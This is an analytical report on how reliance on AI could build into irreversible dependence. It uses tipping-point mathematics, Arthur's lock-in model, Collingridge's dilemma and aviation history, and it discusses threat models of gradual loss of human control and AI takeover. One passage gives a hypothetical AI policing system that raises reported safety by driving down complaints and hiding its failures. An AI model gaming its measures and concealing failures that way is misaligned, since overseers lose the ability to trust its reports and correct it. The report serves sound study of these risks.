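# Can AI tipping points be recognised before they are passed? How reliance on useful but risky systems builds up

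## What do "tipping point" and "point of no return" mean when said of AI?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a tipping point usually means a threshold after which a change reinforces itself, and a point of no return means the moment after which people can no longer undo it. Both terms are older than the debate about AI. Air navigators calculated points of no return for their flights, and ecologists and climate scientists have a mathematical theory of tipping points. Applied to AI, the terms express a worry that people will adopt systems because they are useful, tolerate their occasional failures, and later find that they can no longer do without them.

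In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital buys an AI system that reads X-rays and CT scans. At first the radiologists check every result and catch most of the system's mistakes, and queues shorten. After two years they check only the doubtful scans. Three radiologists retire and the hospital leaves their posts empty. Ward doctors, who now get an answer in minutes, order twice as many scans. Junior radiologists learn to supervise the system and seldom read a scan from scratch. In the eighth year the supplier triples its price, and the board asks what it would take to go back. The hospital would need a dozen specialists, whom it cannot recruit, and years of retraining for the ones it has.

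On the day of purchase, the hospital could have cancelled the contract and lost little. The board found out in the eighth year that the hospital could no longer go back, but this was already true before then. The point of no return may have been the retirements, the doubling of scans, or the arrival of the first juniors who never learned to read scans unaided, though none of these looked like a threshold at the time. There may also have been no single moment, if going back became a little harder every month until the board was no longer willing to do it.

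*Reliance* is using a system for a task that people would otherwise do themselves or by other means. *Dependence* is the loss people would suffer if the system went away, given the alternatives that remain. A hospital that sends every scan through an AI system that reads them, but keeps a full rota of practised human readers, relies on the system heavily but depends on it little. A rural clinic that uses the same system only twice a week relies on it little, but it depends on it heavily if nobody within a day's drive can read those scans. Usage figures therefore measure reliance, but they are a poor guide to dependence unless we also know what people could fall back on.

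A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which self-reinforcing change carries a system into a different state. In the hospital, the remaining readers might have less time per scan and so hand more scans to the machine. They would then get less practice and the job would attract fewer trainees, leaving even fewer readers. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) adds that the change is abrupt even though conditions have changed only gradually. It also calls such changes "sometimes irreversible", so people may be able to undo some of them.

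### The ball in the well

The usual picture is a ball at the bottom of a well, with a ridge on one side and another well beyond it. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the shape of the ground represents the conditions the system is in. After a small push, the ball rolls back. In the hospital example, the first well is the state in which staff use the AI system but could work without it. Its slopes are whatever restores that state after a bad month, such as recruitment, training, or a manager who insists on practice. The second well is the state in which nobody can read the scans without the AI system.

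In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) sorted the ways a ball can leave its well into three kinds.

In bifurcation-induced tipping, conditions change gradually and the well grows shallower until, at a critical level called the bifurcation, it disappears and the ball rolls away without any push. At the hospital, each year's intake of trainees might shrink a little until the department can no longer replace the people who leave. This kind of tipping may come with warning signs, because a ball in a shallow well takes longer to roll back after each push, an effect scientists call critical slowing down.

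In noise-induced tipping, the well is still there, but a random shock throws the ball over the ridge. For example, half of a hospital's radiologists might fall ill in one winter, leading the hospital to hand all scan reading to the machine and never resume the old routine. Dakos and colleagues expect little warning of such events. They also note that the two routes commonly mix, since a ball leaves a shallow well more easily than a deep one. After years of low recruitment, an ordinary bad winter could therefore be enough to tip the hospital, and an inquiry would probably name the winter as the cause.

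In rate-induced tipping, the well keeps its depth but moves sideways as conditions change. The ball rolls along inside the well if it moves slowly, but if the well moves fast, the ball lags behind, the ridge passes beneath it, and the ball ends up outside. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies a model of plants and grazing animals in which the animals thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly but die out if it speeds up quickly. Animals graze less on vegetation that has grown too tall or dense (rabbits avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators), so plants that get ahead of the herd get further ahead. A state with a healthy herd exists throughout, but the herd fails to keep up with it when plant growth speeds up too quickly.

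One of the examples that Ashwin and colleagues give is small enough to solve on paper. Let x be the position of the ball, and let the landscape slide at a constant speed r, so that its displacement λ grows as dλ/dt = r. The ball moves according to

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where μ is a fixed positive number that sets the distance between the well and the ridge. Now measure the ball's position relative to the moving ground, y = x + λ. This gives

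dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

The ball can come to rest relative to the ground only if the right-hand side can equal zero, which requires r to be no larger than μ. Below that speed, a ball that starts in the well stays in it, trailing the bottom by a constant distance. Above that speed, the ball has no resting place and escapes from any starting position, even though the well is as deep as before.

Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* that when people are changing their surroundings fast, this kind of tipping matters more than the slow approach to a critical level. That concern seems to apply to AI too. A hospital might cope with a system introduced over fifteen years, which is long enough to train people for a new division of labour, but not with the same system introduced over two. In that case, a search for the critical level of AI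 use would miss the problem, which is the speed of adoption.

The picture of two wells with a ridge between them is a hypothesis when applied to a hospital's dependence on AI, and even more so when applied to a society's. Ashwin and colleagues wrote about the climate, and O'Keeffe and Wieczorek about herbivores, and both had equations for the systems they described.

### Tipping without no return, and no return without tipping

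People often use the two terms as synonyms. They come apart in both directions.

A system can tip and later return to its earlier state. Ritchie and colleagues list a blackout as one of the alternative states of a power grid, and engineers restart grids after blackouts. In other cases return is hard because of *hysteresis*, meaning that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. Restoring the old conditions makes the old state possible again, but the system stays in the new one. To bring it back, someone has to force it out of the new state directly, or push conditions much further back than where they started, until the new state can no longer persist.

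Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built hysteresis into a model of people who hand tasks to AI and lose the skill to do them. In their equations, the state in which people have lost the skill and delegate everything is stable at any level of AI capability, so making the AI weaker again does not bring people out of it. Ending the delegation does, but they expect relearning to take longer than any institution plans ahead. This result comes from a model, not from observing a workforce, but it shows how a change can be called "irreversible" when it could be reversed, only more slowly than anyone would wait for.

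A system can also pass a threshold without tipping if conditions reverse soon enough. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek compare what happens when a change lasts with what happens when it reverses. They use "points of return" for cases where a lasting change would tip the system but the reversal saves it, and "points of no return" for cases where the system tips despite the reversal. For the simplest kind of threshold, they confirm an approximate rule that the time a slowly changing system can stay past the threshold without tipping is inversely proportional to the square root of the overshoot, so going four times as far past it halves the time. They also find "return tipping", in which the reversal itself tips a system that would have been safe had conditions stayed where they were. In the hospital, this would be like the board panicking and switching the system off overnight, before anyone has practised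 working without it.

Conversely, a *point of no return* can occur without a threshold in the system, because it is the moment after which a given group can no longer reverse a change on terms it would accept. Suppose that going back would cost the hospital 2 million in the first year, and that the sum grows by 1.5 million every year. A board willing to spend 10 million can still go back in year six, at 9.5 million, but not in year seven, at 11 million. This happens without any stable state vanishing or feedback loop starting. A health ministry willing to spend 30 million has until year nineteen, so the same change has a different point of no return for each group.

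The same holds in aviation, where the term comes from. *Point of no return*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, defines it as the farthest point from base that an aircraft can reach and still get home with a given safety margin of fuel. If the aircraft has fuel for E hours on top of that margin, and flies out at speed O and home at speed H, it must turn round after E × H / (O + H) hours. With nine hours of fuel, 500 knots outbound and 400 knots home against the wind, that is four hours, or 2,000 nautical miles out. If the airline requires one more hour of fuel in reserve, the point moves about 220 nautical miles closer to base, though the aircraft and the weather are the same. Refuelling from a tanker in the air moves the point outward. Military jets can do this but airliners can't, as SlashGear's *What Is The Point Of No Return On Flights* notes.

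Flight crews and dispatchers calculate the point of no return before take-off and update it during the flight. To do the same, the hospital board would need to know how many retired readers would come back, how long the others would take to relearn, and how many patients would be harmed in the meantime. It probably knows none of these things, so it could pass the point while everything it monitors looks normal.

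### Kokotajlo's point of no return

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) brought the term "point of no return" into the debate about catastrophic risk from AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. He argued that people should plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", rather than the date when AI systems visibly take charge. That day could come years before the milestones that forecasters usually track, such as a doubling of world output in four years or the deployment of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can).

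Kokotajlo offers three scenarios in which it is already too late, although no AI rules anything. In the first, a dangerous system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to dissuade them. In the second, AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no warning gets through. In the third, which is closest to the hospital, fairly weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy while safety research lags, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or keep them out of positions of power.

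Kokotajlo's definition refers to a group, "we AI risk reducers", so the date of the point of no return depends on who belongs to that group and what they can do. A government with the power to close data centres would reach it later than a handful of researchers would. The word "day" is also too precise, since Kokotajlo concedes that influence may decline over several years and may have begun to do so already. The concept gives a reason to look for a point of no return before the catastrophe itself, but it is not evidence that such a point exists or is near.

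### Three things that people call an AI tipping point

The term "AI tipping point" causes much confusion because it can refer to a level of capability, a level of social dependence, or the loss of human control.

A capability threshold concerns what AI systems can do. One example is the deployment of superhuman AGI. Park and colleagues propose another, a level of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses in their model. Capability alone doesn't create dependence, because people must also use the system. People can also depend on a system without losing control to it. For example, modern cities would be in serious trouble without electricity, but people still decide how those cities are run.

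Unlike electricity, AI systems may pursue goals, and people may hand them decisions as well as tasks. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe how dependence could then turn into loss of control. They assume that AI becomes good enough for people to want to automate most of the economy, but that people do not understand the systems well enough to be sure they pursue what their operators want. Their example is a policing system that raises the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding its failures. People can correct or remove the system if they notice this early, but doing so may be very difficult or impossible once it is integral to how society runs. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that a gradual loss of control, which people do not quite realise until society depends on AI almost entirely, may be more plausible than a sudden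 takeover by a single machine. Others have since developed a related hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in society's institutions.

The argument is conceptual and both assumptions are open to dispute, but it describes a simple link between control and dependence. Control over a system includes the power to switch it off, and the more a society depends on the system, the more harm switching it off would do. A society could therefore formally keep that power long after it had stopped being willing to use it.

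The rest of this report is about the tipping point in social dependence and this link to control. The first question is whether there is a threshold at all, or whether dependence only increases gradually, with each group having its own point of no return. The second is whether anyone could see a threshold in time, if there is one.

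## How does reliance build up when each step is reasonable?

Each decision in the hospital example was reasonable. After buying a system that shortened queues, the board left posts empty that it no longer seemed to need and let doctors order scans that had become cheap. Such decisions can still add up to dependence, and most of the mechanisms are older than AI.

### Benefits in one place, risks in many

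A buyer sees the benefit of a new system within weeks, while the risk may not show up at all during a trial. If the scan reader made a grave error once in every 50,000 scans, a trial on 5,000 scans would contain no such error about nine times out of ten. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how whole institutions could come to rely more on AI systems without anyone intending harm, because simple cost-benefit analyses favour systems that seem more efficient than human decision-makers. Those systems may sometimes make much worse decisions than people would, even if their decisions are better on average.

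The risk also falls largely on people who did not make the decision. In an example with invented figures, 200 hospitals have radiologists who help each other out when a system fails. One hospital saves 400,000 a year by leaving three radiologist posts empty. The smaller pool of radiologists adds 600,000 a year in expected harm across all 200 hospitals, but this hospital's share is only 3,000, so its board correctly concludes that it gains 397,000. If all 200 boards do the same, each hospital saves 400,000 but bears 600,000 in expected harm, leaving it 200,000 a year worse off. If each hospital's decision added only 300,000 in expected harm, the same decisions would leave them all better off. A board can't tell from its own accounts which of the two situations it is in.

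### Building around the system

Once the system works, people invest in things that make sense only with it. The hospital connects it to the patient records, buys scanners that feed it, and rewrites its referral rules. This commitment often outlasts the equipment, for reasons the economic historian Douglas Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*. Railways replace their track and their wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old parts that remain, so the gauge (the width between the rails) stays the same even after every rail and wagon has been replaced. The world's most common gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson, who built early railways, kept the gauge he knew, although most engineers since have favoured a broader one. The hospital's contracts for scanners, records and reading software will likewise expire in different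 years, and each time the sensible purchase will be the one that fits the other two.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, thought this was the most common way for a technology to become entrenched. People adopt it because it suits current conditions, but by the time those conditions change, the users and the machinery around it have adapted to it.

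Meanwhile the older alternatives can get worse, sometimes because of other people's choices. Puffert recounts work by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who control pests partly with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills these insects, so a farmer whose neighbours all spray may have to spray too. In the hospital, the retirements and the loss of skill through lack of practice also make the older alternative worse. So does the doubling of scans, which is easier to overlook. Even if the hospital had kept all its readers in full practice, they could now handle only half the work.

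Dependence on a system grows as people invest in it and get more from it, and as the alternatives they could fall back on close. It can grow even in a year when usage stays flat.

### Competitors, and machines that check machines

A board that understood all this might decide to go slowly, but competition could make that difficult. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a paper on national security by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. In a passage on the erosion of control, they expect those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions to fall behind competitors who do. They think replacing human managers with AI will then seem inevitable, although nobody set out to give up authority, because the alternative is an immediate economic disadvantage.

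Imagine two firms that read scans for hospitals. One has a radiologist confirm every result and answers the next day, while the other answers within the hour. If clients can't tell which is more accurate, they go to the faster firm, and the careful one must drop its checks or close. Its managers may know exactly what they are giving up. A rule that bound both firms would help them, but better information would not.

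In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, dependence on AI then leads to more dependence. AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, and later run projects, departments and supply chains too large for any person to oversee. Once they set the pace of work, people need more AI to keep up. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI systems may produce work and audit trails that people cannot supervise unaided, which leads them to rely on AI auditors.

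Suppose the hospital's staff can check 100 scans a day and the system reads 1,000. The hospital buys a second program that picks out the 100 most doubtful. This is a sensible use of the staff's limited time, but they now see only the scans that the second program selects, so nobody will see an error that both programs make. The hospital also cannot drop the second program while it keeps the first.

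Hendrycks and colleagues expect the process to end in an "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. They compare this to the power grid, which people could switch off only at immense cost. They expect the same in defence, because a force with AI would outmatch one without it.

The passage is a scenario and contains no data on how far any firm or army has moved towards this kind of reliance. It assumes that organisations run by AI outperform the others even after their failures are counted, and that governments do not impose the same limits on all competitors. Either assumption could be wrong. Still, the paper's own advice to governments is a small example of the pressure it describes. It includes carefully integrating AI into military command and control, because this is "increasingly essential" for military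 strength.

### Weizenbaum on indispensability

The worry about entanglement goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), he argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the structure's vital parts that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He admitted that this is virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity "may constitute an irreversible commitment".

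Weizenbaum's historical claim is more substantial. He wrote that post-war society did not need the computer to survive, but that government, business and industry embraced it so uncritically that it became essential to the survival of society *in the form that the computer had helped to shape*. Similarly, by the eighth year the hospital cannot do without the scan reader, but the scan reader is the reason it has so many scans and so few people to read them. Someone who asks at that point whether the hospital needs the system will be told yes, and might wrongly conclude that it always did.

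Speed was an argument for relying on computers from the start. According to a blog post on Weizenbaum's book, *computer power conserves power* (2021), Weizenbaum cited a memorandum to the US Navy in which the computer engineer J. W. Forrester argued that, whatever the advantages of human judgement, the speed of communication inside a human organisation was the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument about tempo today.

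Kevin Kelly, a writer and editor at *Wired*, answered Weizenbaum by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, which reads just as well. Printing was not necessary for society's survival either, but became so through enthusiastic adoption. Kelly concluded that a technology is not worrying just because it is pervasive, indispensable and irreversible, and that the record of printing and writing is even a reason to celebrate.

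Kelly is right that dependence is not the same as harm. But he could choose printing as his example because it turned out well, and people still adopting a technology do not yet know whether it will. His substitution also does not answer Weizenbaum's warning about commitment, since by his account nobody could have withdrawn printing either.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

We can't tell from Weizenbaum's argument when the commitment becomes irreversible. That requires a model, and the best known is Arthur's, published in its final form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It deals with *increasing returns*, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Arthur's simplest case is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they mix. But a chance event as small as a dog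 running into the road can put one side far enough ahead that everyone joins it.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real market. Hospitals are replacing an old routine for reading scans and choose between two new ones. In option A software reads first, and in option B people read first with better tools. Hospitals of type R prefer A by 9.75 units, and hospitals of type S prefer B by the same amount. Both types are equally common, they arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Every earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 to its value, for example because more suppliers and training courses exist for it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

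| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 9.75 + 0.5 n_A | 0.5 n_B |
| Type S | 0.5 n_A | 9.75 + 0.5 n_B |

At first each type follows its own preference. A hospital of type S chooses A over B once 0.5 n_A exceeds 9.75 + 0.5 n_B, which happens when A leads by more than 19.5 adopters, so in practice by 20. From then on both types choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gets another adopter. Likewise, if B gets 20 ahead, both types choose B from then on. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical summary of the model, calls this threshold "a point of no return".

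Before the threshold, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. The squared lead grows by one per adopter on average, and lock-in happens when it reaches 20 × 20, so lock-in takes an average of 400 adopters. If it happens at exactly 400, the count is 210 to 190, and the winner has a 52.5% share.

Nobody could recognise the lock-in from that count, because even if the hospitals ignored each other and followed their own preferences, one option would be ahead by 20 or more after 400 arrivals about one time in three. But an observer who knew the payoffs could work out the threshold before the first hospital chose, by dividing 9.75 by 0.5. She could also calculate the odds along the way, such as a 75% chance that A wins when it is ahead by 10. She could not name the winner at the start, because that depends on the order of arrival.

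An observer who doesn't know the payoffs would have to watch the sequence of choices, which changes at the threshold from a mixture into an unbroken run of A. Runs of ten turn up by chance in about a third of sequences of this length, so a careful observer might wait for twenty, by which time the lead is about 40. At a lead of 20, a subsidy of just over 0.25 per hospital would have brought type S back to B. At a lead of 40 the subsidy has to be more than 10.25, and a hundred adopters after lock-in it has to be more than 50. A regulator that could pay 5 per hospital would have run out of time when the lead reached 30. In the terms used earlier, the tipping point is the same for everyone, but the point of no return comes a little later and depends on who is paying, and the signal in the choices comes later than both.

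Arthur's model also allows competing technologies to share the market. They do so if returns diminish with adoption, as with hydroelectric dams once builders have used up the good sites. They can also do so if the advantages of adoption level off. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

Arthur's model describes two new technologies competing to replace an outdated one, so applying it to AI also takes some care. If B were the way hospitals have always read scans, it would start with a lead of thousands, and the model would predict that hospitals never adopt AI. The first wave of adoption therefore needs another explanation, such as a benefit large enough to outweigh that lead. Whether AI adoption then shows increasing returns, and how steep they are, has to be measured rather than derived from the model.

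### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Lock-in would matter less if markets usually chose well, or corrected themselves when they did not. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that markets usually do. They distinguish three situations that people often confuse. In the first, history determines the outcome but does no harm, as when one of two equally good formats wins by chance. In the second, the choice turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people could have recognised and reached a better outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a market failure, and they think such cases are very hard to find.

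The argument depends on an example from Arthur's 1989 paper in which all adopters have the same preferences. Option A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Option B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. Everyone picks A because the first person to choose B would get only 4, even though a hundred adopters would get 1,750 in total if they all chose B and 1,450 if they all chose A.

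Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this is a business opportunity. Someone who owned B could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90. The ten after that would otherwise have no preference, so a token sum would be enough to win them over. After those thirty, B is better than an A that nobody has adopted. The owner could charge the next ten adopters up to 3 each and the ten after them up to 6 each, and would recover the 90 by the fiftieth adopter. For harmful lock-in to persist, someone has to know that B is better and still fail to make money from it.

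The evidence for the famous examples of harmful lock-in has also turned out to be weak. Liebowitz and Margolis show that the Betamax and VHS video formats were technically very similar, although many people believe that Sony's Betamax was better and lost anyway. The exception was that the larger VHS cassette held more tape. VHS reached four hours of recording when Betamax reached two, which mattered to buyers who wanted to record films and football games. The case of the QWERTY keyboard is less clear-cut. The economic historian Paul David had presented it as an inferior layout that survived because typists trained on it and offices bought what typists knew. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6%. Puffert mentions an expert estimate of about 10%, but accepts that switching would probably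 not pay.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David replies that the sceptics reason in a circle. He objects to the inference that a better keyboard cannot exist because, if it did, some company would already have adopted it. That inference assumes that markets correct their mistakes, which is the point in dispute. He also asks why only those who doubt that markets end up near the best outcome should bear the burden of proof.

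Britain's coal wagons support David's side better than his keyboard example does. Puffert reports that British railways used small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked them in 1915. The historian Van Vleck has defended them as suited to small deliveries, but another historian, Scott, found that few customers benefited from small deliveries and that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would come only after most of the old wagons had gone. The problem ended soon after the state nationalised the railways and the collieries. Liebowitz and Margolis could still argue that changing the law earlier might have cost more than it saved, and Puffert concedes that nobody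 has done that calculation.

The sceptics seem right that lock-in is no proof of harm. David accepts this in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, where he holds that dependence on past choices is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. It is much less clear that the sceptics' reassurance applies to dependence on AI. Their remedy needs an owner who profits from steering people towards the better option. The scan reader has such an owner, but no one owns a country's ability to read scans without it. A hospital that pays to train readers may lose them to the hospital next door, so it has little reason to pay. Ministries, armies and public hospitals are also not private firms in a competitive market, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves say that less is known about lock-in outside markets.

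Their way of sorting cases also leaves out the kind that matters most for whether people can recognise a point of no return in time. They set aside mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, because by their standard such mistakes are not inefficient.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they know the harm, economic and social life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended favouring choices that people can correct later.

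Both halves of the dilemma are plausible given the mechanisms above. A trial misses rare failures, and every year of building around the system makes it harder to leave. But the dilemma need not hold in every case. It holds only if acting becomes harder than people will accept before they know enough about the harm to act, and that order isn't guaranteed.

Railway gauges show both outcomes within a single technology. In Puffert's account, early builders everywhere served local traffic and did not foresee that long-distance traffic would make differences in gauge expensive. The cost of correcting this later varied between networks. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but when demand for long-distance transport grew, the railways cooperated and quickly settled on one. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892, after more than half a century. Spain's network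 had grown large before the value of converting it was apparent, and an estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has prevented the change.

The coal wagons are a different kind of exception, because their inefficiency was publicly known by 1915. For decades, the obstacle was that the people who would have had to pay for the change were not the ones who would have gained from it. The cost of changing also does not always rise with time. It fell in Britain when ownership changed, and on some farms when pests became resistant to the pesticides. Some societies have given up technologies they depended on. The dilemma is therefore best read as a tendency, strongest where many parts have to change together, the costs and benefits fall on different people, and adoption is fast.

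Faster adoption leaves less time to investigate a system before lock-in. In Arthur's model, lock-in took 400 adopters on average. If one hospital adopts a day, that is about thirteen months, which is long enough to complete a six-month inquiry. At ten a day, it is forty days. Faster adoption does reveal some harms sooner, because an error that occurs once in 50,000 scans turns up earlier when more scans are read. Other harms take just as long to appear at any speed of adoption. If trainees who never learned to read scans unaided turn out to be poor supervisors, this will take perhaps ten years to show, and with a faster roll-out, more hospitals will have reorganised around the system by then.

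## What does aviation show about depending on a technology that sometimes fails?

Commercial flying is a useful comparison for AI because people took it up while it was still dangerous, came to depend on it, and kept careful records of its failures. Pilots also face a version of the hospital's problem, since they now supervise machines that do most of the flying.

### Safer, and harder to do without

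Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). Their figures include deliberate attacks on aviation but exclude deaths from Covid-19 caught on board. At the 1968–1977 rate, about 14,000 of the roughly 5 billion passengers carried in 2025 would have died. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports 387 deaths that year (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, 2026).

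As flying became safer, people flew more. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts 1.8 million flights by commercial jets in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025. Meanwhile, some alternatives to flying disappeared. By the end of the 1950s more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea. Ocean liners kept losing passengers, and the liner *United States* stopped sailing in 1969, followed by the *France* in 1974. Travellers had good reason to choose the faster journey, and nobody decided that regular sea crossings should end. People could have managed without transatlantic flights in 1955 but would have had great trouble by 1975, and it would be hard to name the year in which that changed.

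The number of fatal accidents depends on which flights and crashes each organisation counts. By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports a rise from seven to eight. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes others, such as flights that reposition an aircraft. Airbus counts three for 2025, because it covers only larger jets and leaves out the worst crash of the year until investigators have classified its cause. In that crash, an Air India Boeing 787 came down shortly after take-off, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Averages over several years are more informative, and they still show fatal accidents becoming rarer. IATA reports one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

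### From crash to repair

Barnett attributes the improvement to technology such as collision-avoidance systems, to extensive training, and to the work of regulators and accident investigators. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, obliges the state where an airliner crashes to investigate, with the aim of preventing further accidents rather than assigning blame. Investigators recover the flight recorders, work out what happened and recommend changes. The regulator can then order every operator of that model to replace a part or change a procedure. Before a new model enters service, the manufacturer has to convince the regulator that it is safe, which usually takes years. Later changes to the design also need approval.

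A crash near Washington in December 1974 shows how the routine works and why it needs reports of failures that hurt nobody. The crew of a TWA Boeing 727 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then required airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground. It also set up a confidential scheme for reporting incidents, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots need not report their mistakes to the body that can take away their licences. Many countries have since made reporting serious incidents compulsory.

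Airbus credits terrain warnings and better navigation displays with cutting the rate of fatal crashes of this kind by 87% between the second generation of jets and the third. Such comparisons somewhat overstate the technology's effect, because training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

The routine also works less well than its reputation suggests. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports due from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19%. Across the other regions, though, higher completion rates don't consistently go with lower accident rates. The former Soviet countries that IATA groups together completed the most reports, 81%, but have the second-highest accident rate, while North Asia completed 67% and has the lowest. Reports are probably only one influence on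 safety, and airlines everywhere can learn from investigations that others paid for.

### When the aircraft stopped flying

Interruptions to flying give a rough measure of how much people depend on it. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, US controllers ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land, and passenger flights only began to resume two days later. Most of the economy could cope with such a short gap, but the airlines could not, because passengers stayed away even after the airspace reopened. Within two weeks Congress had voted the airlines 5 billion dollars in compensation and up to 10 billion in loan guarantees.

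In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed most of northern Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, and about 10 million passengers had to change their plans. Many finished their journeys by train, coach or ferry. Kenyan growers threw away flowers they could not fly to Europe, and BMW and Nissan stopped some production lines because they lacked parts. The week before, few of these companies would have called themselves dependent on aviation.

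The authorities closed the airspace because ash can stop all the engines of an aircraft at once, as it did to a British Airways Boeing 747 over Java in 1982. Pilots had therefore been told to avoid ash altogether. On 20 April, with the ash still in the air, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority agreed with the engine manufacturers on a concentration that aircraft could safely fly through, and flights resumed. Whittlestone and Clarke's point about control applies here, because the regulators could legally have kept the airspace closed for a month, but after six days hardly anyone was willing to bear the cost. Test flights and the manufacturers' data supported the new limit, so it was not simply a surrender to pressure. But the manufacturers could have produced a limit years earlier, and did so only when the old rule became expensive.

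The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted much longer and caused less disruption. In October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS, flight-control software that relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world had grounded all of the nearly 400 MAX aircraft, and the FAA kept them grounded for 20 months.

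The grounding cost Boeing many billions of dollars, but passengers barely noticed it. The MAX made up less than one in fifty of the world's airliners, and airlines could keep older aircraft in service or lease others. In the last eight months of the grounding they hardly needed replacements, because the pandemic had emptied the airports. Regulators can clearly withdraw one model of aircraft, but it is worrying that they waited for a second crash to do it. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft then with little disruption to passengers, but it warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

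### The deaths on the road

Withdrawing from a technology can also do harm. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many Americans died because they drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001. Passenger miles flown were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead, but driving on rural interstate highways, where most long journeys take place, grew by 5.2% in those three months, after growing by 1% earlier in the year.

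For each month from October 2001 to September 2002, Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal road crashes with the average for the same month in the five years before 2001. He added nine crashes a month to this baseline because crashes in 2001 were already slightly above average before the September 11 attacks. There were 317 more fatal crashes than the adjusted baseline in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 more in the following nine, a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, six times the number of people who died on board the four hijacked aircraft.

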